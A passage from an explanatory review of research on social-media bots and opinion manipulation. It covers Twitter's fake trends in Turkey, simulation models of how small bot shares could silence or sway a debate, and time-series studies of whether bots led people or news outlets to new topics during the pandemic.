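Facebook introduced a trending list in 2014 and dropped it in 2018. Instagram and TikTok show people popular content based on their own past activity, so a whole region does not see a single list. Coordinated accounts still try to exploit hashtags there. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) identified accounts that posted the same hashtags in the same order at matching times, often with identical videos, but it did not measure whether this made any topic popular.

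Twitter kept its trending list, but in September 2020 it began to show representative tweets and some explanation beside trends. The next month it added more context for users in the United States, ahead of the presidential election. Turkey got less help. Elmas and colleagues had told Twitter about the deletion flaw in July 2019, and the company acknowledged that the attacks were real. When they wrote again in June 2020, Twitter replied that it would pass the details to the relevant team. The attacks were continuing in April 2023, a month before the Turkish election, when 9 to 35 percent of top trends were fake, depending on the day.

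Twitter removed or locked thousands of the accounts involved at least six times after June 2018. Operators soon replaced them, and 59 percent of the accounts that Elmas had identified in the archive still existed in February 2023. The purges lowered the number of fake trends for some months but left the flaw in place. Elmas and colleagues had proposed a simpler remedy: counting deleted tweets against a phrase when ranking it.

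X now lists several safeguards, including filters for spam, bots and new accounts, but does not mention deleted posts. In the European Union, it does not personalise the trends beside the home timeline. TechIssuesToday has described a test that replaced the trending list with headline stories for some users in the United States, Canada and Colombia.

Outsiders have lost a way to check for manipulation. Twitter's data used to identify the app that sent each tweet, but X no longer provides this information. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (Pote, Flammini and Menczer, 2026) found that the app information modestly but consistently improved the detection of coordinated accounts in 43 influence operations that Twitter had taken down between 2018 and 2021.

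## Simulations that put the threshold at 2 to 10 percent

The idea that a few percent of accounts can tip a debate comes from agent-based models, in which many simulated people follow simple rules and influence one another. Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019), in *Are social bots a real threat?*, put the threshold at 2 to 4 percent. Chun Cheng, Yun Luo and Changbin Yu put it at 5 to 10 percent in *Physica A* in 2020. Both teams drew on the spiral of silence theory.

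### A thousand people who speak or keep quiet

In the simulation by Ross and colleagues, people never change their minds and only decide whether to speak. *The influence of community structure on opinion expression* (Cabrera, Ross and colleagues, 2021) sets out the rules in full. The two papers share three authors, but the later one has no bots.

The program creates 1,000 simulated people and randomly makes each one for or against something, with equal odds. It also gives each person a random reluctance to speak, between 0 and 1, and a random starting level of confidence. Links run both ways, so two linked people always hear each other, and a few people have far more links than the rest.

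In every round, each person counts the neighbours who are speaking, ignores the silent ones, and works out the climate of opinion:

climate = (supporters − opponents) / (supporters + opponents)

The result is −1 if every speaking neighbour disagrees and 1 if they all agree. The person adds it to a running total that cannot go below zero, and the total determines a confidence between 0 and 1:

confidence = 2 / (1 + e^(−total)) − 1

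(Cabrera and colleagues print this formula without the final −1. That must be a mistake, because confidence would then never drop below 1 and nobody would fall silent.) People speak if their confidence exceeds their reluctance and otherwise keep quiet. Bots hold one opinion and always speak.

Suppose a woman has a reluctance of 0.2 and a running total of 0.5, which gives her a confidence of 0.24. Two of her neighbours speak for her view and two against it, so the climate is 0 and she keeps speaking. If a bot that opposes her view joins as a fifth neighbour, the climate drops to −0.2, her total to 0.3 and her confidence to 0.15. Her confidence is now below her reluctance, so she falls silent. Her two supporters have each lost an ally, which may silence them too. If nothing else changes, her total reaches zero two rounds later, and by then even a very outspoken person in her place would have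 stopped speaking.

Because the total accumulates, a small imbalance that lasts will eventually have as much effect as a large one. This is why the simulated debates almost always end with a winner, with or without bots. Cabrera and colleagues report that the speaking minority shrinks to about 1.5 percent in a network without separate communities. They also found that changing people's starting levels of confidence and reluctance made almost no difference to the outcome.

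The Star's *How social bots tip the scales in public debate on social media* (2019) reports that bots raised their side's chance of winning from 50 to 66 percent. The bots made up 2 to 4 percent of the network, or roughly 20 to 40 accounts.

Ross and colleagues found that the view of the most central person in the network became the final consensus 60 to 70 percent of the time. This suggests that having that person on a side improves its chances about as much as 20 to 40 bots do.

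Bots also make up a larger share of the accounts still speaking as people stop. If bots are 3 percent of the network and half the people stop speaking, bots make up about 6 percent of those still speaking. With the same drop, a threshold of 2 to 4 percent of the network equals about 4 to 8 percent of the accounts that a pandemic study would have counted.

#### What the result depends on

Ross and colleagues give their result for a highly polarised debate and say it depends on the bots' position in the network and how densely people are linked. The Star reports that bots are more effective the more human they seem. Under the rules above, people give a bot the same weight as any other neighbour, so the simulated bots are already as convincing as they could be.

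The even split of opinion matters most. If everyone speaks at first and the bots sit at random places in the network, bots that make up 3 percent of the network offset a public divided 51.5 to 48.5 against them. If the public is divided 60 to 40, bots must make up a sixth of the network for the two sides to be equally loud. Cabrera and colleagues tested the rules without bots and found the outcome more sensitive to this split than to anything else they varied. Once fewer than about 30 percent of people held the minority view, almost nobody voiced it.

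Real networks also contain communities whose members mostly talk to one another. When Cabrera and colleagues split the network into two communities, 2.5 percent of the people on the losing side were still speaking at the end. With ten communities, up to 10 percent were still speaking, because some communities settled on the opposite view from the rest. Bots that swayed one community might therefore not sway the others. Adding links between communities removed this protection.

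### Two different two-thirds

Cheng, Luo and Yu concluded that bots need to be only 5 to 10 percent of participants for their view to become dominant, meaning that over two thirds of the population hold it. Ross and colleagues also report a figure of two thirds, but theirs is the share of simulation runs that the bots' side wins. A side could win only two thirds of the runs but hold 98 percent of the population each time it wins, or it could win every run with 67 percent. The two papers' thresholds are therefore estimates of different quantities.

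The share of people said to hold the bots' opinion may also be only the share who express it. Cheng, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Social bots and mass media manipulated public opinion through dual opinion climate*, extended the work with a model in which opinions are fixed and people only choose whether to speak or stay silent. They still write that the proportion of people "holding" the bots' opinion rises. Since nobody in the model can change opinion, they must be counting only the people who speak.

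The 2022 simulation had 1,000 accounts, of which 1 to 10 percent were bots placed at random. The people were split evenly between the two opinions. Cheng and colleagues averaged 1,000 runs for each setting. The bots' side gained steadily as the share of bots rose, and the researchers judged 5 percent enough to manipulate public opinion.

They then added news media that reach everybody at once, with a weight between 0 (people ignore the media) and 1. When the media took the opposite side from the bots, a weight of 0.15 cancelled out the effect of a 5 percent share of bots, and a higher weight reversed the majority. The weight needed to cancel the bots' effect rose roughly in line with their share. The 5 percent threshold therefore applies to a public that gets no news from the press, which was not the situation in spring 2020. Media on the same side as the bots added to their effect.

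### From the simulations to the pandemic papers

The threshold reached the public before the pandemic. In February 2019, The Star ran a report from the German news agency dpa that opened by calling bots "well capable of shaping public opinion" but later quoted the conditions about polarisation, position and density.

In 2020 Shi and colleagues brought the simulations into pandemic research by citing the 5 to 10 percent range beside their own estimate of the bot share. Their data did not measure opinion, and the simulation seemed to link the bots' presence to their influence. In their discussion they say they confirmed that bots "were intentionally engaged in manipulating public opinion", although they could not infer the accounts' intentions.

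Later papers repeated the conclusion about influence. Weng and Lin, reviewing earlier work in 2022, say that bots spread anger to humans in the American discussion. Zhang and colleagues describe bots as an "invisible hand" that shapes public opinion on health.

The comparison is also weak because every bot in the simulations pushes the same side of one question, whereas the pandemic bots favoured topics from both sides of American politics, and many took no side. The share to compare with a threshold is that of bots on one side of a single question minus that of bots on the other side, and no pandemic study estimated it.

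### Why a threshold depends on the model

Some models have no threshold. The simplest is the voter model, which mathematicians have studied since the 1970s. In each round, every person adopts the opinion of one account picked at random. Let b be the bots' share of the population and x the share of people who currently support the bots' side.

The chance of picking an account on the bots' side is b + (1 − b)x, which counts the bots and the people who agree with them. The fraction of people on the other side, 1 − x, switches at that rate. A person already on the bots' side switches away after picking a person from the other side, which has a chance of (1 − b)(1 − x). The change in support is the difference between the two flows:

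dx/dt = (1 − x)[b + (1 − b)x] − x(1 − b)(1 − x) = b(1 − x)

The switches that people cause in one another cancel out, and only the pull of the bots remains. Since b(1 − x) is positive until everyone agrees with the bots, any number of bots wins in the end. Their share sets only the speed. Starting from support x₀, the solution is

x(t) = 1 − (1 − x₀)e^(−bt)

and support takes ln(1.5)/b, or about 0.405/b, rounds to go from 50 to 67 percent. That is about 13.5 rounds if bots are 3 percent of the population, 4 rounds at 10 percent, and 405 rounds at 0.1 percent. Anyone who ran this simulation for 15 rounds and defined success as a two-thirds majority would report a threshold of just under 3 percent. After 150 rounds the threshold would be under 0.3 percent.

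In this model, b is the chance that the account a person copies is a bot, so it is closer to the exposure share than to the account share. With the Dunn team's vaccine data, moving from 50 to 67 percent would take about 10 rounds if b is the account share of 3.9 percent and about 135 if b is the exposure share of 0.3 percent.

#### Committed accounts on both sides

Real debates also include people who will not budge. Let a be the share of accounts that always back the bots' side, c the share that always back the other, and x the support among everyone else. The same reasoning gives

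dx/dt = a(1 − x) − cx

and support settles around a/(a + c). Only the ratio between the two committed groups affects the long-run average, while their total size sets the speed. If 3 percent of accounts are bots and 1 percent are committed opponents, support ends up around 75 percent. If 6 percent are committed opponents, it ends up around 33 percent, and the bots lose from an even start. A discussion in which bots are 9 percent of accounts, with 5 percent on one side and 4 percent on the other, would settle around 56 percent.

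This version does have a threshold. If a fraction s of the population is committed to each side before the bots arrive, support reaches two thirds when (s + b)/(2s + b) = 2/3, which simplifies to b = s, so the bots have to be as numerous as the committed people on one side. The threshold is 3 percent if 3 percent of the population is committed to each side, and 20 percent if 20 percent is.

#### How much people listen to one another

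Singh, Moharir and Saharsrabudhe (2026), in *Opinion Dynamics with Memory Loss and Communication Delays*, worked out exact conditions for a more general model. Each person voices one of two opinions, with a probability that combines a constant baseline, c, with what the person remembers others saying. The remembered statements have a total weight k, which is less than 1. Without bots, everybody settles at the same probability of voicing opinion 1:

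p* = c / (1 − k)

A bot voices opinion 1 with a fixed probability η, which Singh and colleagues call its strength. They prove that, in a network of any shape, a single bot raises everybody's long-run probability of voicing that opinion if η is above p*. If a public voices an opinion 70 percent of the time, a bot that voices it 60 percent of the time will lower that share slightly. The network's shape affects the size of the shift. In a network where one hub influences everyone else, linking the bot to every account shifts people more than linking it to the hub alone. Opposing bots cancel out only if their pulls above and below p* balance for every person.

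The threshold here is in the bot's strength, not in the number of bots. To get a share, suppose a bot has the same weight α in everybody's decisions. Singh and colleagues then give the long-run probability as

p = [(1 − α)c + αη] / [1 − (1 − α)k]

If the bot always voices opinion 1, then η = 1. If the public would be evenly split without the bot, the baseline is c = (1 − k)/2. Setting p to two thirds then gives α = (1 − k)/(3 − k). The table shows this weight for several values of k.

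| Weight people give to what others have said (k) | Weight the bot needs for a two-thirds majority (α) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 9.1% |
| 0.9 | 4.8% |
| 0.95 | 2.4% |

As k approaches 1, people do little but copy, and the share of bots needed to win falls toward zero, as in the copying model. A threshold between 2 and 10 percent requires k to be between about 0.78 and 0.96, meaning that people take most of what they say from others. Singh and colleagues offer their formulas as a theoretical benchmark, and nobody has measured k, so we can't tell which row of the table describes Twitter.

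### Models in which placement or activity matters more than number

Keijzer and Mäs (2021), in *The strength of weak bots*, asked how bots' posts can spread widely when few people have direct contact with bots. They simulated 144 people in a ring, each linked to the 12 nearest. Each person holds three beliefs, and each belief has three possible versions. One belief might concern the origin of the coronavirus, with versions such as an animal source, a CIA weapons programme or theft from a Canadian laboratory.

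In each step, one account tells a neighbour a belief on which they differ. The neighbour adopts it with a probability equal to the share of beliefs the two already have in common, so accounts that agree on nothing never influence each other. A single bot then joins with fixed beliefs, including one that no other account holds at the start, so that the spread of that belief is easy to trace.

Keijzer and Mäs varied the proportion of people linked to the bot and the proportion of messages it sent, each from 5 to 95 percent. They ran each of the 100 combinations 25 times until no belief could change any further. On average, the bot's belief spread less when the bot had more links or sent more messages. When the bot sent 15 percent of messages and had links to 5 percent of people, its belief reached about 84 percent of the population, nearly all of them people without a direct link to it. With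 links to 95 percent, it reached about 77 percent. (These totals assume that the published figures are shares of the whole population.)

This happens because a loud bot changes its contacts too much. Once they share most of the bot's beliefs, they have little in common with their friends, who stop listening to them. A quiet bot changes its contacts slowly enough for them to keep influencing others. The effect persisted when people sent each message to all their contacts at once and when the researchers replaced some of the ring's links with random ones.

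In the simulation by Ross and colleagues, nobody stops listening to a neighbour, which helps to explain why a bot's connections are an advantage there. A real network probably combines the two models, since people unfollow accounts they find alien but also hear plenty of opinions they dislike. Keijzer and Mäs also ran their simulation until nothing could change, so even a slow bot had time to take full effect, whereas an argument over a drug or a lockdown may be over in weeks. They simulated only one bot, so their view that the number of bots matters less than it seems is an inference they did not test by adding more.

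*Social Media Networks, Fake News, and Polarization* (Azzimonti and Fernandes, 2018) simulates a network of about 4,000 accounts modelled on Twitter. People in the network estimate something unknown, such as how well masks work, by combining their own unbiased information with their friends' opinions. Two bots steadily send out false information, one towards each extreme. Only 15 percent of people, or about 600, fail to recognise it as false.

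The two bots, 0.05 percent of accounts, produced substantial misinformation and polarisation because their followers passed the distortion on to friends who would have dismissed the bots. The outcome depended on the bots' centrality, meaning how well placed they were to influence the network. When the bots were more central on average, people became more polarised but less misinformed, since the opposing pulls partly offset each other. When one bot was more central than the other, opinion moved towards its extreme. Sending more messages increased the bots' influence, but with diminishing returns.

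Azzimonti and Fernandes also tried a rule that people listen only to others with fairly similar views. The rule reduced both misinformation and polarisation, because people ignored the extreme bots early on while accurate information kept arriving. Keijzer and Mäs likewise report that a bot loses its audience when its views are too far from people's own.

The share of 0.05 percent is less alarming than it sounds because the researchers gave the bots 600 followers who believe them. *Information Pollution by Social Bots* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) makes a similar point with a model in which people prefer good information but have limited attention. In that model, getting into a critical fraction of the network mattered more than posting attention-grabbing content. This threshold is for how much of the network the bots reach, and a few bots with many followers could pass it more easily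 than many bots with none.

Bots might not need followers to shift opinion if the platform's recommender system learns from their activity. Pescetelli, Barkoczi and Cebrian simulated a single bot, 1 percent of the population, on a platform where a recommender system chose what people saw. The bot's activity changed what the system had learned about its users, and the average opinion shifted. Almost everyone moved towards a more extreme view, including people who had not interacted with the bot. This could matter for Twitter's ranked timeline, but the simulated recommender was simple.

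#### One account in fifty

*Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks* (Kainz, Sulik and colleagues, 2026) simulates a network of 50 accounts in which one, or 2 percent, is a manipulator that always lies and tries to persuade everybody that it is honest. The other 49 gossip about who is trustworthy and update their views after each conversation. One lie in ten comes with a giveaway sign, so the others have some evidence against the manipulator. The manipulator broadcasts praise of itself to an audience of five or six, compared with about three for the others, and flatters dishonest accounts in private so that they will speak well of it.

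Kainz and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times for each setting. When people preferred to discuss accounts they already knew about, the manipulator often achieved a reputation above 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1 in a small-world network, one with close-knit groups and a few links between them. An equally dishonest account that didn't use the manipulator's tactics typically reached about 0.4. When people picked their topics at random, the manipulator's reputation fell to about 0.1.

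The number of manipulators, their tactics and the type of network were the same in both cases. With random topics, the manipulator still had many conversations in the small-world network, but a central position no longer improved its reputation. Kainz and colleagues suggest that paying attention to a wider range of topics could protect people against propaganda, but they have not tested whether real people would do this.

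The table compares the simulations. The 2020 study is missing because its measure closely resembles that of the 2022 follow-up.

| Study | People and other accounts | Accounts pushing a view | Share | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | 1,000 | About 20 to 40 bots | 2 to 4% | Bots' side wins two runs in three |
| Cheng and colleagues | 1,000 | 10 to 100 bots | 1 to 10% | 5% enough to manipulate opinion, but media can cancel it |
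| Keijzer and Mäs | 145 | 1 bot | 0.7% | Belief reaches about 84% if the bot has few links and sends 15% of messages |
| Azzimonti and Fernandes | About 4,000 | 2 bots | 0.05% | Substantial misinformation and polarisation |
| Kainz and colleagues | 50 | 1 manipulator | 2% | Reputation often above 0.95, or about 0.1 with random topics |

### How well the models match real people

The spiral-of-silence simulations take their rules from research on people, such as questionnaires that measure reluctance to speak, but nobody has checked their results against a real debate. Cabrera and colleagues say that testing the results would probably need a large survey of what people think about a topic and whether they say so publicly. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025) did something similar in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*. They asked active members of political communities on Reddit how willing they were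 to post on contentious topics, and compared their private views with their public ones. Such surveys could show how strongly people react to being outnumbered, but not how many bots it takes to make them feel outnumbered.

Some evidence suggests that the simulated people are too sensitive. Cabrera and colleagues cite research in which what people saw online only slightly affected their sense of what others thought. In the model, a person falls completely silent if the speaking neighbours who disagree with them outnumber those who agree by just one for long enough. If a neighbour's opinion had a weaker effect that wore off with time, small imbalances would not build up, and bots would probably need a larger share. In experiments with real people, the tipping point for committed minorities has been higher, at about a quarter of the group in the best-known case.

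The simulated bots also have a guaranteed audience in every round, unlike most real bots. The models don't show how long anything takes, since a round could represent an hour or a month. Azzimonti and Fernandes gave their network the structure of Twitter, which addresses part of the problem, but the threshold also depends on numbers that the network's structure doesn't provide, such as how many people believe the bots.

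Despite these weaknesses, the simulations show that a small group that never stops talking could silence a larger one without persuading anybody, which is hard to see by counting tweets. They also show the need to measure who hears the bots, how evenly people are divided, and how much people influence one another. The threshold will differ between debates if these factors differ, so no single percentage can apply to Twitter as a whole.

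### Speaking up and paying attention

The spiral-of-silence models contain only one topic, which everybody already knows about, so they cannot show bots drawing public attention to something new. Their results even suggest that human activity might fall when bots succeed, because Cheng and colleagues found that more people fell silent as the bots' manipulation grew stronger. Measuring attention by the number of human posts would then show a decline, even if people were reading as much as before.

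For the same reason, the thresholds cannot explain a rise in human posts about a topic that bots had promoted. Explaining that would require a model in which topics compete. Lou and colleagues include limited attention, but they study how bots lower the quality of information. Kainz and colleagues let people choose topics, but the topics are other accounts' reputations, and the manipulator aims to be trusted.

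The copying model can give a rough estimate if x is the share of people talking about the bots' topic. Suppose 3 percent of accounts are bots that always post about that topic, 10 percent are journalists, officials and campaigners who always post about other things, and everyone else copies the topic of an account picked at random. The bots' topic would settle at 3/(3 + 10), or about 23 percent of ordinary people's conversation. If the number of bots doubled, the share would rise to 6/16, or about 38 percent. It would grow steadily with no tipping point, and it would shrink if more accounts always posted about other things.

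## Whether people and news outlets followed bots to new topics

If bots draw people to a new topic, people should post more about it after the bots do. Duan and colleagues looked for this order in tweets and news stories from March to May 2020. They found that people usually turned to a topic before bots did. Bots turned to some topics before news outlets, mostly liberal ones, but the evidence for that is weaker.

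### Testing who moved first

The researchers ran the tweets and 50,356 news stories through a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. The stories came from six American outlets, which the study classes as liberal (MSNBC and HuffPost), centrist (The New York Times and The Washington Post) or conservative (Fox News and Breitbart). The model estimates how much of each text belongs to each topic, so a story might be 60 percent about testing and 40 percent about the economy. Four of the researchers then read the typical words and texts for each of the 50 topics and discarded 17 that were irrelevant, not in English or too muddled to interpret, which left 33.

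Next they measured how much attention each of five groups (bots, people and the three kinds of outlet) gave to each topic on each of the 92 days. Attention here means how much a group published about a topic, not how much anyone read. The groups publish very different amounts, so the researchers rescaled each series to run from 0 on the group's quietest day to 1 on its busiest:

attention = (day's total − lowest total) / (highest total − lowest total)

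The last step was a regression. Let N be the attention that one kind of news outlet gives to a topic and B the attention from bots. In its simplest form, the regression is

N(today) = a + b × N(yesterday) + c × B(yesterday) + error

The term with b accounts for the topic's earlier attention, since a subject in the news yesterday will probably be in the news today. If c is zero, yesterday's bot posts add nothing to the prediction. A Granger test checks whether c is further from zero than chance would usually make it. The full model also includes yesterday's attention from the other three groups, and it has a similar equation for each of the five groups. The researchers considered lags of up to 11 days and chose a lag of one day.

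A positive result shows only that one series helps to predict another. If bots and news outlets respond to the same event and bots are quicker, the bots' posts will predict the coverage without having caused it. The test can also miss real influence. If people respond to bots within an hour, both series rise on the same day, and the previous day's bot posts may not improve the prediction.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Intermedia Agenda Setting during the 2016 and 2020 U.S. Presidential Elections*, studied how news outlets follow one another over time. They caution that their results are only suggestive, because outlets may be responding to the same events rather than to one another. An experiment can avoid this problem by choosing the dates at random. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, randomized when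 news stories ran, which let them separate the effect of the stories from the effect of events.

### Bots, people and newsrooms in spring 2020

The table shows on how many of the 33 topics each group moved a day before or after the bots.

| Group | Group moved first | Bots moved first |
|---|---|---|
| People on Twitter | 10 topics (bots' attention rose) | 3 topics (people's attention fell) |
| Liberal outlets | None | 6 topics (coverage rose) |
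| Conservative outlets | None | 2 topics (coverage rose) |
| Centrist outlets | 4 topics (bots' attention fell) | None |

People led bots on ten topics, including panic shopping, school closures, cancelled sports and travel bans. After a jump in people's posts, bots' posts stayed higher for three to ten days. This is unsurprising because three quarters of the bots' posts were retweets, which have to come after the original.

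A rise in bots' attention did not come before a rise in people's attention on any topic. On cancelled sports, travel bans and criticism of wishful thinking, it came before a fall in people's attention. Duan and colleagues suggest that the public may have moved on to other issues once bots had amplified these.

A simpler explanation is that bots lagged behind people. On all three topics, people's attention also predicted a rise in bots' attention a day later. If people take up a topic for two days and then drop it, while bots copy them a day late, bots will be busiest just as people lose interest. The model includes only the previous day's posts, so bots' posts from yesterday would act as an indirect measure of what people posted two days ago. The regression could then give bots a negative coefficient even if they had no effect on people.

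The liberal outlets' six topics were dogs and the virus, people's experiences of symptoms, food and cooking, test availability, the failures of Trump's response, and the removal of Captain Brett Crozier. (The US Navy relieved Crozier of command of an aircraft carrier in April 2020 after his letter asking for help with an outbreak on board reached the press.) The conservative outlets' two topics were racism and xenophobia, and masks and personal hygiene.

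The researchers conclude that partisan newsrooms took up topics that bots amplified when those topics suited their politics. Some topics fit this conclusion, above all Trump's response and Crozier's removal, but it is harder to see a liberal slant in recipes. They argue that conservative outlets took up racism and hygiene because these topics fit conservative narratives about race and personal responsibility, but almost any topic could be made to fit in this way after the fact.

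News outlets followed bots on eight topics. Only one of these, the failures of Trump's response, was among the nine political topics that bots covered more than people did. Conservative outlets did not follow bots on China or hydroxychloroquine, even though both topics suited their politics.

### How much of this could be chance

There are 264 tests, covering 33 topics, four other groups and two directions. At the usual 5 percent significance level, about 13 would pass by chance even if no group were connected to another. Twenty-five passed, 14 for a link from other groups to bots and 11 for a link from bots to other groups.

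The 11 significant results are the ones that matter for bot influence, but chance alone would produce 6 or 7 on average in 132 tests at the 5 percent level. If the tests were independent, chance would produce 11 or more about 7 percent of the time. The article mentions no correction for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common one, divides the 5 percent level by the number of tests, which gives a limit of about 0.0004 for 132 tests. None of the 11 would meet that limit, since the smallest p-value among them is 0.002, for liberal coverage of Crozier. Two links from people to bots, on cancelled sports and travel bans, have p-values well below it.

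However, that correction is strict and can hide a pattern spread over many weak results. Liberal outlets followed bots on 6 of 33 topics, when chance would produce 1 or 2. Chance would produce six or more about once in 180 tries, or once in 45 allowing that any of the four groups might have stood out. All eight links from bots to news outlets were also positive, whereas about half of chance results should be negative. These calculations treat the topics as independent, but several would have risen and fallen together. Still, there was probably some real connection between what bots posted and what liberal outlets published the next day.

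The study's evidence about the other outlets is weaker than it might seem. The six outlets together published about 547 stories a day, or roughly 180 for each pair of outlets. An average topic takes up 2 percent of the text, or less than four stories' worth, so two extra articles could greatly change its daily value. With series this noisy, the test could easily have missed a modest link between bots and centrist coverage.

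The researchers repeated the analysis with a lower bot score cutoff and checked the tests with a second kind of regression, and the results largely held. These checks show that the findings don't depend on details of the method, but they can't rule out a coincidence in the data because they use the same 92 days.

### Events that moved everyone

Even a real connection between bot activity and later news coverage does not necessarily mean that bots influenced the coverage. When the navy removed Crozier, automated accounts could retweet the news within minutes, while a newsroom needed time to write about it and could keep returning to the story for days. Bots would have moved first because retweeting is faster than reporting.

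The model partly accounts for events that both people and bots react to by including people's attention. If both reacted to an event equally, the people's series would capture its effect and the bots' series would provide no extra information. But no daily series measures an event perfectly. People's posts come from a small sample of tweets and include a lot of unrelated chatter, so bots that mostly retweet politicians and headlines could provide extra information about the day's news.

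Coverage by other newsrooms is another possible common cause. The model includes only six outlets and leaves out the Associated Press, CNN and local newspapers. If a wire story broke on Monday, bots could share it that day and HuffPost could follow it up on Tuesday. The researchers removed influential news outlets' own accounts, but bots' retweets of those accounts presumably stayed in the data. Newsrooms do seem to follow one another. In the two elections that Chen, Liu and colleagues studied, high-credibility outlets usually led the others.

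The case for influence rests partly on how journalists work. Duan and colleagues cite an experiment in which journalists who often used Twitter judged headlines from anonymous tweets to be as newsworthy as headlines from the Associated Press. *Social media bots influence political news coverage* (Singh, 2024) cites a 2018 survey in which 59.8 percent of journalists said they used social media to find ideas for stories. An editor who sees a subject gathering retweets cannot easily tell how many came from bots. It is therefore plausible that editors followed bots to new topics, but the time series cannot show that any did.

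### Hour by hour in January 2020

Zhao and Zhang (2023), in *Time Change in Agenda Setting*, found that bots led people. They collected 205,625 English tweets containing the word "coronavirus" from 26 January to 1 February 2020 and counted them by the hour. They labelled accounts that scored above 3 on Botometer's five-point display scale as bots. They found 1,291 media accounts by checking verified accounts by hand, so "media" in this study means Twitter accounts, not articles.

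| Direction | p-value | Strongest response | Response lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots to public | 0.026 | 1 hour | 9 hours |
| Media to public | 0.006 | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| Media to bots | 0.028 | 8 hours | 40 hours |
| Bots to media | 0.25 | | |
| Public to bots | 0.13 | | |
| Public to media | 0.26 | | |

The public followed both media accounts and bots, and bots followed media accounts. Bots did not follow the public, and media accounts followed neither group. Media also mattered more over time. After 20 hours, media posts accounted for about 37 percent of the unpredicted variation in the public's posts, compared with 13 percent for bot posts.

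The researchers found influence in both directions only when they divided the tweets into 21 narrower issues, such as symptoms, medical supplies and donations. At least one group led another on 18 of these issues. The researchers found such a lead in 32 of 126 tests, compared with the 6 expected by chance. The public led bots or media on a few issues, including patients, donations and prayers. Responses to bots peaked after two or three hours and lasted 4 to 20 hours, while responses to media peaked after two to four hours and lasted 24 to 35 hours.

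These results may be consistent with the daily ones, because an effect that lasts nine hours would mostly be over by the next day and a daily test could miss it. But an effect this short would not keep a topic in public attention for long.

The hourly analysis also has other weaknesses. The main series count all tweets about the coronavirus, so only the analysis of narrower issues has much bearing on whether bots drew people to new topics. Hourly counts also rise and fall with waking hours. If media accounts are busiest in the morning and the public in the evening, media will appear to lead the public every day. The article describes no adjustment for this rhythm, and its models use only the previous eight hours of data, which is less than a full daily cycle. The World Health Organization also declared an international emergency on 30 January, in the middle of the week studied.

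The one-hour lag is probably the least reliable number. When bots and people both post more in the same hour, the method needs an assumption about which group moved first. In the published breakdown, bots account for 18 percent of the unpredicted variation in people's posts in the first hour, and media for exactly zero. The method produces an exact zero for any group placed after the public in the assumed order, which implies that the order was bots, the public, then media. If the public had come first, the bots' figure would also have been zero. The Granger test ignores movements within the same hour, so the link between bots' and people's posts doesn't depend on this assumption. The response had a second peak at seven hours, which may be a better estimate of the delay.

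Zhao and Zhang also suggest that bots slowed the media's influence, because the media led the public by 12 hours in the model with bots and by 2 hours in the model without them. But the second model used only two hours of past data, compared with eight in the first, which could explain the difference.

Their earlier paper, *Issue Shifting and Attribute Salience* (Zhao and Zhang, 2022), reports more influence in both directions, but it concerns the US-China trade dispute, not the pandemic. Bots led the public on which issues to discuss. Sometimes bots also led the public on which aspects of an issue to stress, sometimes the public led bots, and sometimes each influenced the other. Media led both groups on issues but followed bots in negative tone.

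### Later studies

The most recent study of this kind, *Social bots as agenda-builders* (2026) by Arceneaux, Anderson and colleagues, covers Ohio's 2022 elections. The researchers used 935,021 tweets from campaigns, newspapers, the public and 2,064 accounts that a detection tool had labelled as bots. They measured attention to 17 issues with keyword lists and ran Granger tests between the groups.

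The public led bots on eight of the 17 issues, much as people had led bots in the pandemic data. Bots led the campaigns on four issues, the press on one and the public on one. At the usual 5 percent level, chance alone would produce about one such result for each group, so there is no sign that bots drew the press or the public to new issues. The campaigns responded more to bots, especially in tone, and the link was about twice as strong for negative sentiment as for positive. *Social bots used in political campaigns can amplify messages and influence sentiment*, from the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, describes the bots' overall impact as "moderate."

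Campaigns could still pass a topic on to the public, since they speak directly to voters and reporters. This route would be longer than the one through newsrooms, and tests on pairs of groups might miss it. The campaigns may also have been responding to the same events as the bots, or to the members of the public the bots were repeating.

#### Known bots and individual readers

A South Korean study provides stronger evidence that bots can shift public attention. In *Disinformation Spillover*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2024) studied the "Druking" scandal, in which an operator used bots to fake engagement on a busy news portal. They knew which accounts belonged to the operator, so they did not need a bot detector. They also had logs of ordinary users' clicks, so they could compare users who were exposed to the manipulation with users who were not.

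Exposed users went on to pay disproportionately more attention to political news, and to the political keywords and sentiment that the operator favoured. The effect continued after they left the manipulated page. The study measured attention directly by tracking which stories they read, what they searched for and what they clicked on, whereas the Twitter studies can only count posts.

Unlike most pandemic bots, the bots in the Korean operation needed no followers of their own, because fake votes can change a comment's position on a page that many people already read. The result is therefore better evidence about bots that manipulate rankings, such as those behind Turkey's fake trends, than about bots that post to a small audience.

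#### What happened to news coverage when bots lost access

Singh tried to find better evidence of cause and effect by using a sudden change at Twitter. From November 2022, faults and then new rules disrupted the data service that many bots relied on. If bots had been making some politicians look popular, those politicians should have lost followers, and perhaps news coverage, while other politicians should not have.

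The study, a preliminary draft, covers 382 members of Congress. Singh collected the accounts that liked or retweeted each politician's tweets in the weeks around the November 2022 election and ran a sample through Botometer. On average, about 11 percent scored as bots. Singh then compared politicians above and below the median.

Follower counts for politicians with many bots and those with few had moved in parallel for most of 2022. After the disruption, counts for politicians with many bots fell relative to the other group. Their Facebook likes and Instagram followers showed no such drop, so they had not become less popular everywhere. Between December 2022 and February 2024, they also lost mentions in online news and on television relative to the other group.

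This is better evidence for the newsroom route than a Granger test, because the timing came from Twitter's decisions and not from the news. However, it concerns attention to politicians, not topics. The disruption also began in the same month as the election, and Singh found that bot percentages were higher in close races. Politicians in those races would have lost news coverage once the election was over, whatever happened to their bots. The Facebook and Instagram comparisons do not rule this out, because people rarely unfollow a politician when a campaign ends, while reporters do stop writing about the race. Comparing only politicians whose races had been equally close would be a fairer test.

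## Experiments and removal tests with real users

Singh studied a disruption that removed bots from a live platform. More often, researchers delete bots from recorded data and count what is left, which is easier but doesn't show how people would have reacted. Others have measured people's exposure to known covert accounts, paid people to follow a bot, or placed a committed minority in a small group.

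### Deleting bots from recorded data

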